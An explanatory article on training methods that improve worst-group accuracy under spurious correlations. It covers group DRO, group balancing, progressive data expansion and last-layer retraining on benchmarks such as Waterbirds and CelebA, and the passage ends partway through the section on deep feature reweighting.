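# Group-inference, validation-group and group-known methods for worst-group accuracy under spurious correlations

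## Spurious correlations, groups and worst-group accuracy

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is an association between an input's class and some property of the input that does not define the class. The association holds in the training data but may not hold elsewhere. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng et al., 2024) describes neural networks that were trained to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays but relied on metal tokens that differed between hospitals, not on signs of the disease. Such a classifier can be right nearly all the time on data that resemble its training data, but wrong on many of the few cases where the correlation fails.

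Researchers have proposed many training methods to fix this problem. The methods differ mainly in how many examples a person must first annotate with the misleading property, called the spurious attribute. The core feature, by contrast, defines the class and stays predictive when the spurious attribute changes. Annotation costs money, so the practical question is how much it improves accuracy.

### How the correlation arises in Waterbirds

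Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the standard example, the Waterbirds image dataset, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted each one onto a background of either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The classifier must label each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull or a pelican, or a landbird, so the bird is the core feature. The background is the spurious attribute, because in the training set 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land.

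Sagawa and colleagues introduced this correlation deliberately. Ye and colleagues attribute such correlations in ordinary datasets mostly to selection bias, for instance when a dataset over-represents some combinations of class and attribute, or is too small to distinguish a simple wrong explanation from the right one.

Standard training exploits the correlation because of what it optimizes. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) picks the model parameters $\theta$ that minimize the average loss over the $n$ training examples:

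$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its class, $f_\theta$ the classifier and $\ell$ the loss on one example. The formula does not distinguish the bird from the background. A rule that uses only the background classifies 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95%) correctly, and the 240 images it misclassifies carry only 5% of the weight in the average. If the spurious attribute is also easier to learn than the core feature, ERM will favour it, as Ye and colleagues explain.

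Whether the network classifies those 240 images correctly depends on how freely it can fit the training data. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, to convergence, it classified every training image correctly. On new images, it reached 97.3% accuracy on average but only 60.0% on its worst combination of bird and background, so perfect training accuracy doesn't show that a classifier has escaped the correlation. With a strong penalty on large weights, the network could no longer fit every training image, and its accuracy on the worst combination fell to 35.7% in training and 21.3% in testing, while average test accuracy was still 95.7%.

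Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, varied the strength of the correlation. ERM's accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background was 91.9% when each class appeared equally often on both backgrounds, 73.8% at the usual correlation of 95%, and 38.4% when the training set had no exceptions. They then tested the same networks on birds against plain grey, and this accuracy was about 94% in all three cases. So the networks had learned to recognise the birds fairly well even where their predictions on ordinary images relied on the background. Methods that refit only a network's last layer depend on this.

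### Groups, average accuracy and worst-group accuracy

To measure the failure, researchers divide the data into groups. A group $g = (y, a)$ holds all examples that share a class $y$ and a value $a$ of the spurious attribute, so two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups. Let $\text{Acc}_g$ be the share of test examples in group $g$ that the model classifies correctly. Worst-group accuracy (WGA) is the lowest of these:

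$$\text{WGA} = \min_{g} \text{Acc}_g$$

Average accuracy weights each group's test accuracy by the group's share of the training set, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group:

$$\text{Average accuracy} = \sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{n}\,\text{Acc}_g$$

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, published ERM's accuracy for each Waterbirds group, and LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, list the group sizes:

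| Group | Training images | Validation images | ERM test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 467 | 99.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 466 | 73.3% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 133 | 72.6% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 133 | 96.3% |

The average accuracy follows from the first and last columns of numbers:

$$\frac{3498 \times 99.3 + 184 \times 73.3 + 56 \times 72.6 + 1057 \times 96.3}{4795} \approx 97.3\%$$

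The same model has a WGA of 72.6%. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training set, so they barely affect average accuracy, which would still be 96.5% if the model misclassified all of them.

Sagawa and colleagues split each class evenly between the two backgrounds in the validation and test sets, because a test set with the training proportions would contain too few waterbirds on land to measure accuracy on that group reliably. The ERM model's unweighted average accuracy on this test set would be about 86%. Weighting each group's accuracy by its share of the training set gives the accuracy a user would see on data like the training data.

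Because of the even split, the Waterbirds validation set has more examples of the minority groups than the training set, even though the training set is four times as large. It holds 133 waterbirds on land and 466 landbirds on water, compared with 56 and 184 in the training set. This matters when comparing methods, because one that trains on the validation set, rather than just tuning on it, gets more than twice as many examples of the rarest group as one confined to the training set. LaBonte and colleagues point out that such a method can improve on Waterbirds without balancing the groups at all. Waterbirds is the only one of the four datasets they study whose validation set departs from the training distribution. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, the rarest group has 1,387 training examples and 182 validation examples.

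Tuning also becomes easier than it would be in practice, as Sagawa and colleagues warn. A random split in the training proportions would leave about 14 waterbirds on land in a validation set of this size. An accuracy near 73% measured on 14 images has a standard error of roughly 12 percentage points, compared with about 4 points for the 133 images in the actual set.

WGA is much less stable than average accuracy. In four papers that use the same type of network, ERM's average accuracy on Waterbirds is between 97.3% and 98.1%. Its WGA is 60.0% in the fully converged run of Sagawa and colleagues, 72.6% in Liu and colleagues, 74.9% in Kirichenko and colleagues, and 80.1% in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (Joshi, Xue and colleagues, 2023). The runs differ in hyperparameters and in when training stops. A method that beats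 ERM by fifteen points in one paper may only match the ERM of another, so comparisons that train every method under one protocol are preferable.

### The datasets

Most of the evidence about these methods comes from seven datasets:

| Dataset | Classes | Groups | Smallest training group | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 2 | 4 | 56 | 4,795 |
| CelebA | 2 | 4 | 1,387 | 162,770 |
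| MultiNLI | 3 | 6 | 1,521 | 206,175 |
| CivilComments | 2 | 4, or 16 that overlap | 12,731 (four-group version) | 269,038 |
| UrbanCars | 2 | 8 | about 10 | 8,000 |
| SpuCoAnimals | 4 | 8 | 500 | 42,000 |
| SpuCoSun | 4 | 16 | about 35 or about 140 | 28,092, in total or per class |

In CelebA, the task is to tell whether a person has blond hair, and the spurious attribute is gender. Blond men and non-blond women both break the correlation. Blond men are the smallest of the four groups, but non-blond women are the largest, with 71,629 training images. Liu and colleagues still list non-blond women among the minority groups, so a "minority" group is not always a small one.

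MultiNLI consists of sentence pairs, and the classifier must decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. The people who wrote the contradictions often used words such as "no" and "never", so negation became the spurious attribute. About 76% of the training pairs with a negation are contradictions, and the smallest group is entailment pairs with a negation.

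In CivilComments, the classifier must label online comments as toxic or non-toxic, and the spurious attribute is the mention of a demographic identity. One version of the dataset uses a single attribute for whether a comment mentions any of eight identities, which gives four groups. The other pairs each identity with each class, which gives 16 groups that overlap because a comment can mention several identities. Scores from the two versions are not comparable. Group DRO, which minimizes the loss of the worst group, has a WGA of 69.9% in the 16-group results of Liu and colleagues and 80.4% in the four-group results that LaBonte and colleagues list.

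The correlation in CivilComments is also weak. In the four-group version, 16% of the training comments that mention an identity are toxic, compared with 8% of the rest. Much of the difficulty comes from toxic comments being rare overall, and Liu and colleagues note that balancing the two classes works about as well on this dataset as group DRO. Success on CivilComments is therefore weak evidence that a method can handle spurious correlations.

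Zhiheng Li and colleagues introduced UrbanCars, a dataset with two spurious attributes, in *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023). It has 4,000 training images for each of two classes, urban cars and country cars. Each image shows a car, a background and a second object, such as a stop sign or a cow. According to *Inference Dynamics* (2026), the background and the object each agree with the class 95% of the time, independently of one another. Both therefore disagree with the class in 0.25% of images, or about ten per class.

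In *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), a ResNet-50 trained with ERM reaches 98.5% accuracy on data with the same proportions as the training set. Accuracy is 8.3 points lower where only the background conflicts with the class, 10.1 points lower where only the object does, and 61.4 points lower where both do. WGA is 20.0%. Either cue can partly make up for the absence of the other, so a test that varied one attribute at a time would miss most of the drop in accuracy.

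Joshi and colleagues made SpuCoAnimals and SpuCoSun to provide datasets with more than two classes. The classes in SpuCoAnimals are landbirds, waterbirds, small dogs and big dogs. The birds appear against land or water backgrounds, and the dogs against indoor or outdoor ones. Each class has 10,000 training images in its majority group and 500 in its minority group. According to the paper's counts, the validation set has 500 majority-group images and 25 minority-group images per class, although the main text calls it balanced. In a minority group of 25, one image changes the group's validation accuracy by four percentage points.

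The task in SpuCoSun is to classify the type of a scene, such as residential or recreational, and the spurious attribute is an artificially generated object in the middle of the picture, such as a watermelon or a basketball. Within each class, 98.5% of the training images show the object associated with that class, and each of the three other objects appears in 0.5%. The group sizes are uncertain because Joshi and colleagues give 28,092 as the number of training images per class in one place and as the total in another. The smallest group has about 140 images if the figure is per class and about 35 if it is the total.

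### Who needs group labels, and for what

A group label identifies an example's group. Every example already has a class label, so adding a group label requires annotating the spurious attribute. Methods can use group labels to fit the model, for model selection (choosing hyperparameters and a stopping point), or both.

Joshi and colleagues sort methods into three families by the labels that enter training. Group-known methods, such as group DRO, need a group label on every training example. Validation-group methods use a small held-out set with group labels, either to fit part of the model or to train a predictor that then labels the rest. Group-inference methods guess the groups in unlabelled training data, usually from the errors or outputs of a first model, and train on the guesses. Model selection cuts across this division:

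| Family | Group labels in training | Group labels in model selection |
|---|---|---|
| Group-known | on every training example | on the validation set |
| Validation-group | on a small held-out set | usually on the same held-out set |
| Group-inference, as usually published | none | on the validation set |
| Group-inference, fully unlabelled | none | none |

Descriptions of a method often say whether it uses group labels in training but not whether it uses them for tuning. The subtitle of *Just Train Twice*, "Improving Group Robustness without Training Group Information", refers only to training. Liu and colleagues tune every hyperparameter on a validation set with group labels, and tuning on average accuracy instead lowers their method's WGA on Waterbirds by 24 points. LaBonte and colleagues are more open than most about this exception, describing last-layer retraining with "no group annotations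 (other than for model selection)". Kirichenko and colleagues observe that virtually all methods in this literature tune on group-labelled data, including those that never train on it. When a title or abstract claims robustness without group labels, it is safest to assume that the method still uses them for tuning unless the experimental details rule this out.

Papers can differ on whether the same algorithm uses group labels. *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024) lists two group-inference methods, EIIL and SPARE, as using group labels "in training or validation", while *Peel, Don't Whack* leaves the labels column blank for both. The tables don't necessarily contradict each other, because neither algorithm specifies how to choose its hyperparameters. Experiments with the same algorithm may or may not use group labels for model selection, so readers have to check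 this for each reported number.

The number of group labels each method uses also affects which comparisons are fair. On Waterbirds, a group-known method uses labels on 4,795 training images and 1,199 validation images. A validation-group method and a group-inference method with standard tuning both use only the 1,199 validation labels, so they require the same amount of annotation. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that anyone who has group-labelled data should use it to find a better model, not just to tune one. Their argument is persuasive when both uses require the same number of labels, but weaker if tuning needs far fewer labels than training.

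Besides the cost per label, group labels require prior knowledge. Liu and colleagues concede that even for a small labelled validation set, the practitioner must know of the spurious correlation beforehand and define groups around it. Only the fully unlabelled setting avoids this during development, and even then the practitioner needs the same knowledge to measure WGA at the end, because the test set needs group labels too.

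## Training with a group label on every example

When every training example has a group label, training can target the groups directly. Joshi and colleagues place group DRO, group balancing and progressive data expansion (PDE) in this group-known family. Group balancing makes every group count equally, while PDE starts on a small balanced subset and gradually adds the remaining data.

### Minimizing the largest group loss

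Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimization, replaces the average in ERM with a maximum. Sagawa and colleagues choose the parameters that minimize the largest group loss:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \max_{g} L_g(\theta), \qquad L_g(\theta) = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $L_g$ is the average loss over the $n_g$ training examples in group $g$, so a group's size no longer affects how much it counts. The 56 waterbirds on land determine the objective whenever their average loss is the highest of the four groups.

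The obvious algorithm would find the worst group at each step and train on that group alone. Sagawa and colleagues found an earlier algorithm of this kind unstable in some settings. Theirs keeps a weight $q_g$ for every group, with the weights adding up to one, and solves

$$\min_{\theta} \max_{q} \sum_{g} q_g L_g(\theta)$$

This problem has the same solution, because a weighted average is largest when all the weight is on the group with the highest loss. But the weights can now move gradually. One update has five steps:

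1. Sample a batch, drawing each group with equal probability.
2. Compute the average loss $L_g$ of each group in the batch.
3. Multiply each weight $q_g$ by $\exp(\eta_q L_g)$, where $\eta_q$ is a step size.
4. Divide the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
5. Update the network by gradient descent on $\sum_g q_g L_g$, using the new weights.

The table works through two updates with invented losses and a large step size, $\eta_q = 0.5$, which makes the changes easy to see:

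| Group | Starting weight | Loss in batch 1 | Weight after update 1 | Loss in batch 2 | Weight after update 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 0.250 | 0.1 | 0.177 | 0.2 | 0.133 |
| Landbirds on water | 0.250 | 0.8 | 0.252 | 0.7 | 0.242 |
| Waterbirds on land | 0.250 | 1.6 | 0.375 | 1.2 | 0.463 |
| Waterbirds on water | 0.250 | 0.3 | 0.196 | 0.4 | 0.162 |

For waterbirds on land, the first update gives $0.25 \times \exp(0.5 \times 1.6) = 0.556$. The products for the four groups add up to 1.483, so the new weight is $0.556 / 1.483 = 0.375$. The network then takes a step in which this group has 37.5% of the weight, compared with 1.2% under ERM. In the second batch, the group's loss has fallen to 1.2 but is still the highest, so its weight rises again. The method has also slightly raised the losses of the two majority groups.

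If the loss is a convex function of the parameters, the algorithm provably approaches the lowest possible worst-group loss, and its expected error after $T$ updates shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$. Neural networks do not satisfy this condition, so only experiments support using the algorithm on them. It adds less than 5% to the running time of ordinary training.

### Why a large network needs regularization

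A large network can fit every training example, which drives every $L_g$ toward zero. Step 3 then multiplies each weight by a factor close to $\exp(0) = 1$, so the weights stop changing, and the gradient in step 5 vanishes whatever the weights are. Such a network minimizes both the average loss and the largest group loss, so the group DRO objective does not favor a network that uses the bird over one that uses the background and memorizes the exceptions.

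Sagawa and colleagues therefore compared ERM and group DRO with and without measures that stop the network from fitting everything. One measure was a much stronger penalty on large weights, 10,000 times the default on Waterbirds and 1,000 times on CelebA. The other was early stopping, after one pass over the data (an epoch) for the image datasets and three for MultiNLI. The table gives WGA on test data, with ERM first and group DRO second:

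| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| To convergence, default settings | 60.0% / 76.9% | 41.1% / 41.1% | 65.7% / 66.4% |
| Strong penalty | 21.3% / 84.6% | 37.8% / 86.7% | no benefit |
| Early stopping | 6.7% / 86.0% | 25.0% / 88.3% | 66.0% / 77.7% |

When both methods are trained to convergence, group DRO's worst-group accuracy is no higher than ERM's on CelebA and barely higher on MultiNLI. On Waterbirds it is 17 points higher, although Sagawa and colleagues describe the two methods as performing similarly in this setting.

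When regularization keeps a network from fitting every training example, the training objective determines where the errors fall. With ERM, the minority groups lose accuracy, while group DRO with the strong penalty still classifies 97.5% of its worst group correctly in the Waterbirds training set. Regularization also narrows the gap between training and test accuracy, so more of that worst-group accuracy carries over to new images.

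Sagawa and colleagues tuned the penalty and stopping point for each method and found that WGA was higher with group DRO than with ERM: 91.4% against 63.7% on Waterbirds, 88.9% against 47.8% on CelebA, and 77.7% against 66.4% on MultiNLI. These gains, roughly 10 to 40 points, are the historical starting point for the field. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues note in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* that researchers often treat group DRO as an upper bound on what a method could achieve. But the gains are this large partly because the baselines were weak. Against the best ERM result quoted earlier for Waterbirds, 80.1%, group DRO's lead would be 11 points instead of 28.

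Even with a strong penalty, small groups overfit more. The gap between training and test accuracy on Waterbirds was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues corrected for this by adding a term to each group's loss before taking the maximum:

$$\min_{\theta} \max_{g} \left( L_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right)$$

With $C = 2$, the value that worked best on the Waterbirds validation set, the term is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Training therefore keeps favouring the small group after its raw loss has dropped to the level of the other groups' losses. The adjustment raised WGA on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, WGA rose by only about one point.

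Izmailov and colleagues tested whether group DRO improves the features a network learns or only how the network uses them. They trained networks with ERM and with group DRO, then refitted the last layer of each on held-out data with balanced groups. Before refitting, WGA on Waterbirds was 68.8% for ERM and 90.6% for group DRO. Afterwards, it was 91.1% for ERM and 90% for group DRO, and results on four other datasets were similar. Most of group DRO's advantage therefore comes from how the last layer weights the features, so the rest of the network may not need group labels.

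### Three ways to balance the groups

Group DRO sets its weights as training proceeds. Group balancing fixes each group's contribution beforehand, in one of three ways:

- Subsampling removes random examples from the larger groups until every group is as small as the smallest.
- Resampling keeps all the data but draws each group with equal probability, so examples from small groups recur often.
- Weighting keeps the data and the usual sampling, and multiplies each example's loss by $n/n_g$.

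Papers use different names for these methods, as LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*. For example, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) call resampling "reweighting" in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, and the "upweighting" baseline that Sagawa and colleagues compared with group DRO is also resampling.

Subsampling costs the most data. The group sizes determine how much is left:

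| Dataset | Training examples | Left after subsampling | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 224 | 4.7% |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 5,548 | 3.4% |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 9,126 | 4.4% |
| CivilComments (four groups) | 269,038 | 50,924 | 18.9% |

Subsampling also discards examples that break the correlation. On Waterbirds, it cuts landbirds on water from 184 to 56, which removes more than half of the 240 such examples in the training set.

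Subsampling can beat weighting by a wide margin in large networks. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks of increasing width on CelebA with the weighted loss. Worst-group accuracy was 74.4% for the narrowest network and below 40% for those wide enough to fit every training example. With subsampling, wider networks did better, and a wide network trained on only 3.4% of the data reached 84.9%.

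Part of the explanation is that weighting the examples has no lasting effect on a model that can fit all of them. If a linear classifier can separate the classes, training it with the usual logistic loss and no regularization converges to the boundary with the widest margin. That boundary depends only on the examples nearest to it, and multiplying their losses by positive numbers does not move it. Subsampling can move the boundary because it removes examples.

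The other part concerns memorization. A network that relies on the background in Waterbirds has to memorize the 240 exceptions, while one that relies on the bird has to memorize every image in which the bird is hard to recognise. If there are more than 240 of those, relying on the background takes less memorization, and Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues argue that training favours solutions that memorize less. In the subsample, 112 of the 224 images are exceptions, so relying on the background doesn't help. They prove a version of this for a linear model whose core feature is noisier than its spurious one, and they acknowledge that real networks may rely on the spurious feature for other reasons, such as its simplicity.

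Resampling and weighting optimize the same objective in expectation, but *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) shows that resampling is more stable when training uses small random batches. In Waterbirds, an ordinary batch of 128 images contains 1.5 waterbirds on land on average, and about one batch in five contains none. Weighting multiplies the loss on each of these images by 86, so the group's influence varies widely from batch to batch. A resampled batch contains about 32 of them, each with a normal weight.

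Resampling's weakness is that it repeats examples from small groups. In the experiments of Idrissi and colleagues, the best resampling run on Waterbirds stopped after three epochs, when it had drawn each waterbird on land about 64 times but only about 64% of the landbirds on land at all. They observe that stopping so early makes resampling resemble subsampling. Without early stopping or a strong weight penalty, WGA over four datasets fell by an average of 12 points for resampling and 10.3 for group DRO, but only 1.5 for subsampling. Subsampling was also the fastest, at 5 minutes per epoch compared with 33 for resampling and 39 for group DRO, and Idrissi and colleagues recommend trying it first.

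LaBonte, Hill and colleagues saw a similar collapse when they balanced classes instead of groups. On CelebA and CivilComments, long training with resampling or weighting lowered WGA to the level reached without balancing, probably because the network overfitted the few examples it saw most. They proposed removing part of the larger classes and then resampling what is left. This mixture beat all three standard forms of balancing on Waterbirds and CivilComments. It could also be used to balance groups, but they tested it only on classes.

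MultiNLI is the main exception to the success of balancing. In tests by Idrissi and colleagues, group DRO scored 8 points higher on it than the best balancing method. Only 7% of MultiNLI's training pairs contain a negation, so the spurious attribute is of little use on most of the data. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too drastic for such a mild correlation, whereas group DRO can adapt its weights to the observed losses. Group DRO can also outperform fixed weights in theory. For convex losses, some fixed set of weights always reproduces the group DRO solution, but finding it is as hard as solving the original problem. For non-convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues construct an example in which group DRO attains a worst-case loss of 0.6 and every choice of fixed weights gives 1.0.

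### Progressive data expansion

PDE tries to combine the balance of a subsample with the information in the rest of the data. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation*, derived it from a model of how a small convolutional network learns. Each input in the model contains a core feature of strength $\beta_c$ and a spurious feature of strength $\beta_s$, and the two agree in a fraction $\alpha$ of the training examples. The network learns the spurious feature first if

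$$\beta_c^3 < \beta_s^3 (2\alpha - 1)$$

At the 95% correlation of Waterbirds, this condition holds once the spurious feature is 4% stronger than the core feature. At 60%, the spurious feature must be 71% stronger. At 50%, the right-hand side is zero, because examples that follow the correlation and examples that break it push the spurious feature in opposite directions and cancel out. Balance therefore matters most at the start of training, when the network comes to rely on one of the features.

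PDE begins by subsampling every group to the size of the smallest, which leaves 224 images on Waterbirds, and trains on this set for a fixed number of epochs. It then adds a few random examples at regular intervals, drawing about equally from each group until the small groups run out, and continues at a lower learning rate. The optimizer keeps its momentum, a running average of past gradients, so gradients from the balanced data continue to influence later updates. PDE returns the version of the network with the best WGA on the validation set.

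Most of the WGA comes from the warm-up. On Waterbirds, WGA was 86.0% after the warm-up and 90.3% after the expansion, which added between three and four points on CelebA and CivilComments. The gradual pace also matters. On synthetic data, gradual expansion gave a WGA of 93.0%, compared with 74.2% for adding everything at once after the warm-up. Resetting the momentum lowered WGA by only half a point on synthetic data but led to a rapid decline on Waterbirds.

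Deng and colleagues say the expansion continues until the network has used all the data. But their best Waterbirds runs added ten images at a time and stopped after processing about 43,000 images, counting repeats. At that rate, the training set could not have grown to even half of the 4,795 available images. The method's success on Waterbirds is further evidence that training on a small balanced set works well on this dataset.

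PDE needed the equivalent of 9 epochs on Waterbirds, compared with 92 for group DRO. Deng and colleagues attribute group DRO's slowness to its balanced batches. If training moves too fast, the network fits the small groups before it has seen most of the large ones, whose gradients then dominate. At PDE's faster settings, group DRO's WGA dropped from 86.7% to 77.3%. But PDE adds three hyperparameters: the length of the warm-up, the number of expansions and the size of each expansion. Adding 50 images at a time instead of 10 lowered WGA by about two points.

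### Shifts within groups and other variants

All the methods so far assume that a group's training examples represent that group, which is doubtful for a group as small as the 56 waterbirds on land. An ambiguity set is the set of test distributions that a method guards against. For group DRO, it contains every mixture of the training groups. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) enlarges this set by also letting each group's own distribution shift by a limited amount.

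In practice, they perturb the network's internal representation $z(x)$ of each example, taken just before the last layer $h_\theta$:

$$\min_{\theta} \max_{q} \sum_g q_g \, \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \; \max_{\|z' - z(x_i)\| \le \epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}} \ell(h_\theta(z'), y_i)$$

Each update first moves the representation a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, then updates the group weights using that higher loss, and finally updates the network. The allowed distance is larger for smaller groups, so it is about eight times as large for waterbirds on land as for landbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues' adjustment $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ scales the same way but only changes how much weight a group gets. The perturbation also trains the network to classify variations absent from the training set.

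To test this, Jo and colleagues left blond men with glasses out of the CelebA training data, then tested on them. Group DRO's WGA fell from 89.3% on the standard split to 59.8%, PDE's from 91.0% to 56.3%, and the hierarchical method's from 90.4% to 72.1%. The hierarchical method lost less than the other two, but still dropped 18 points. On the standard splits it is within about a point of group DRO, so its benefit depends on the minority group changing between training and use.

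An earlier variant, group-conditional DRO, also accounts for differences within groups. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) describes it as weighting individual examples within each group, for cases where the predefined groups do not fully capture the spurious correlations. Unlike the hierarchical method, it can only emphasise examples already in the data.

Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026), in *STaR-DRO*, change the weight update instead. They argue that the standard rule reacts to noisy single-batch losses and always gives easy groups some weight (landbirds on land still have 13% in the worked example). STaR-DRO tracks a running average of each group's loss and raises the weight only of groups that stay difficult. They fine-tuned four Llama language models to annotate messages between patients and clinicians. Standard group DRO reduced accuracy on the three smaller models, while STaR-DRO improved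 all four. But the groups in this task are categories of communication, so the result concerns the algorithm's stability more than its effect on spurious correlations.

### What the methods presuppose

Every method in this family requires someone to identify the spurious attribute and annotate it for each training example. The annotated attribute need not match the spurious one exactly. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with lipstick and four irrelevant attributes on CelebA, group DRO still reached a WGA of 78.9%, compared with 86.7% for the correct attribute. But each additional yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of groups, and that test had 64. In UrbanCars, two attributes already reduce the smallest group to about ten images, so subsampling every group to that size would leave about 80 of 8,000 images.

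The training set must also contain examples of every group, because reweighting can't make up for a missing group. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds falls from 82.2% to 27.6% when the training set has no landbirds on water or waterbirds on land.

The standard benchmarks understate the work of annotation because their group labels are easy to obtain. Sagawa and colleagues added the Waterbirds backgrounds themselves, so they knew each one. CelebA comes with gender labels, and a search for four negation words labels all of MultiNLI. Few real datasets are this easy to label, and *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) concludes that using group DRO in practice will often first require labelling by hand or an automated search for the attribute.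 Labelling a dataset the size of CelebA by hand would mean inspecting 162,770 training images.

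## Training with group labels on a small held-out set

CelebA's validation set has 19,867 images, about an eighth as many as its training set. Some validation-group methods use the group labels on such a set to refit the network's last layer, and others use them to label the training set.

### Deep feature reweighting

Kirichenko and colleagues call their version of last-layer retraining deep feature reweighting (DFR). Let $z(x)$ be the features that a network computes for input $x$ just before its last layer. In a ResNet-50, $z(x)$ has 2,048 entries. DFR has six steps:

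1. Train the whole network with ERM on the full training set, without group labels, balancing or early stopping.
2. Discard the last layer, freeze the rest of the network and compute $z(x)$ for every held-out example.
3. Subsample the held-out examples to the size of the smallest group.
4. Rescale each feature to have mean zero and standard deviation one on this balanced set $B$.
5. Fit a new last layer to $B$ by logistic regression, with a penalty on large weights.
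6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 ten times with new random draws, and average the weights of the ten layers.

With two classes coded as $y = \pm 1$, step 5 solves

$$\min_{w, b} \; \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{i \in B} \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i (w \cdot z(x_i) + b)}\right) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1$$

where $\lVert w \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. This penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, so the new layer ignores the corresponding features. Its strength $\lambda$ is the only hyperparameter that DFR tunes.

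To choose $\lambda$, Kirichenko and colleagues fit the layer on half of the validation set and measure WGA on the other half. On Waterbirds, each balanced subset drawn from half the set has about 66 images per group, or about 266 in total. They then refit with the chosen $\lambda$ on the whole validation set, where each balanced subset has 133 images per group, or 532 in total.

Even 532 images are far fewer than 2,048 features, so an unpenalized layer could fit them perfectly. Removing the penalty lowered WGA from 92.9% to 87.7% on Waterbirds and from 88.3% to 86.0% on CelebA. Averaging fits from several random balanced subsets recovers some of the data that balancing discards. One Waterbirds subset contains only 133 of the 467 landbirds on land, but ten subsets together contain about 97% of them. On CelebA, averaging three fits instead of using one raised WGA from 85% to 88.6%.

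Refitting one layer raised WGA on all four datasets:

| Dataset | ERM, WGA | DFR, WGA | ERM, average accuracy | DFR, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments (16 groups) | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

These results are within about two points of group DRO's published WGA except on MultiNLI, where DFR is three points lower. DFR is also less sensitive to how the network was trained. With one choice of hyperparameters, ERM had a WGA of only 24.1% on Waterbirds, and DFR raised it to 88.0%.

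### Evidence that ERM learns the core features

DFR assumes that ERM learns the core features but gives the spurious ones too much weight in the last layer. The high accuracy of ERM networks on birds against plain grey backgrounds supports this. Kirichenko and colleagues also reversed the Waterbirds task, making the background the class and the bird the spurious attribute. WGA was 77.4% on ordinary images and 93.1% on backgrounds without birds. The networks evidently learn both features whichever one defines the class.

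They also found that the network's output for a Waterbirds image is close to the sum of its outputs for the bird alone and the background alone. This helps explain why changing a linear layer is enough. If the two contributions add up, new weights can reduce one and keep the other.

A harder test used coloured handwritten digits. The task has five classes, each a pair of digits, and each class has a matching colour in the training data. The table shows WGA as the correlation between class and colour increases:

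| Correlation in training | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99.5% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.1% | 66.0% | 40.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DFR | 93.8% | 92.6% | 91.6% | 80.4% | 77.3% |

A network that misclassifies every test image in its worst group can therefore still have useful features for the digits. But training without any correlation gives a WGA of 94.5%, so at correlations of 99.5% and above the features themselves are worse, or at least harder for a linear layer to use.

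Waterbirds is weaker evidence for the hypothesis than its results suggest, because the networks were pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Izmailov and colleagues applied DFR to a pretrained ResNet-50 that had never trained on Waterbirds and still reached a WGA of 88.2%, so most of the bird features may come from ImageNet. CelebA is more informative. Kirichenko and colleagues found that DFR reached 73.1% there with ImageNet features alone and 85.0% with a network trained only on CelebA. That second network must have learned to recognise hair colour through ERM, even though hair colour correlates with gender in the training data.

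### Keeping the refitting data separate

DFR works less well when it refits the last layer on examples the network was trained on. WGA fell from 88.3% to 80.7% on CelebA and from 70.1% to 58.0% on CivilComments when a balanced subset of the training set replaced the validation set. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute the drop to memorization, which makes the features of minority examples in the training data differ from those of new examples from the same group.

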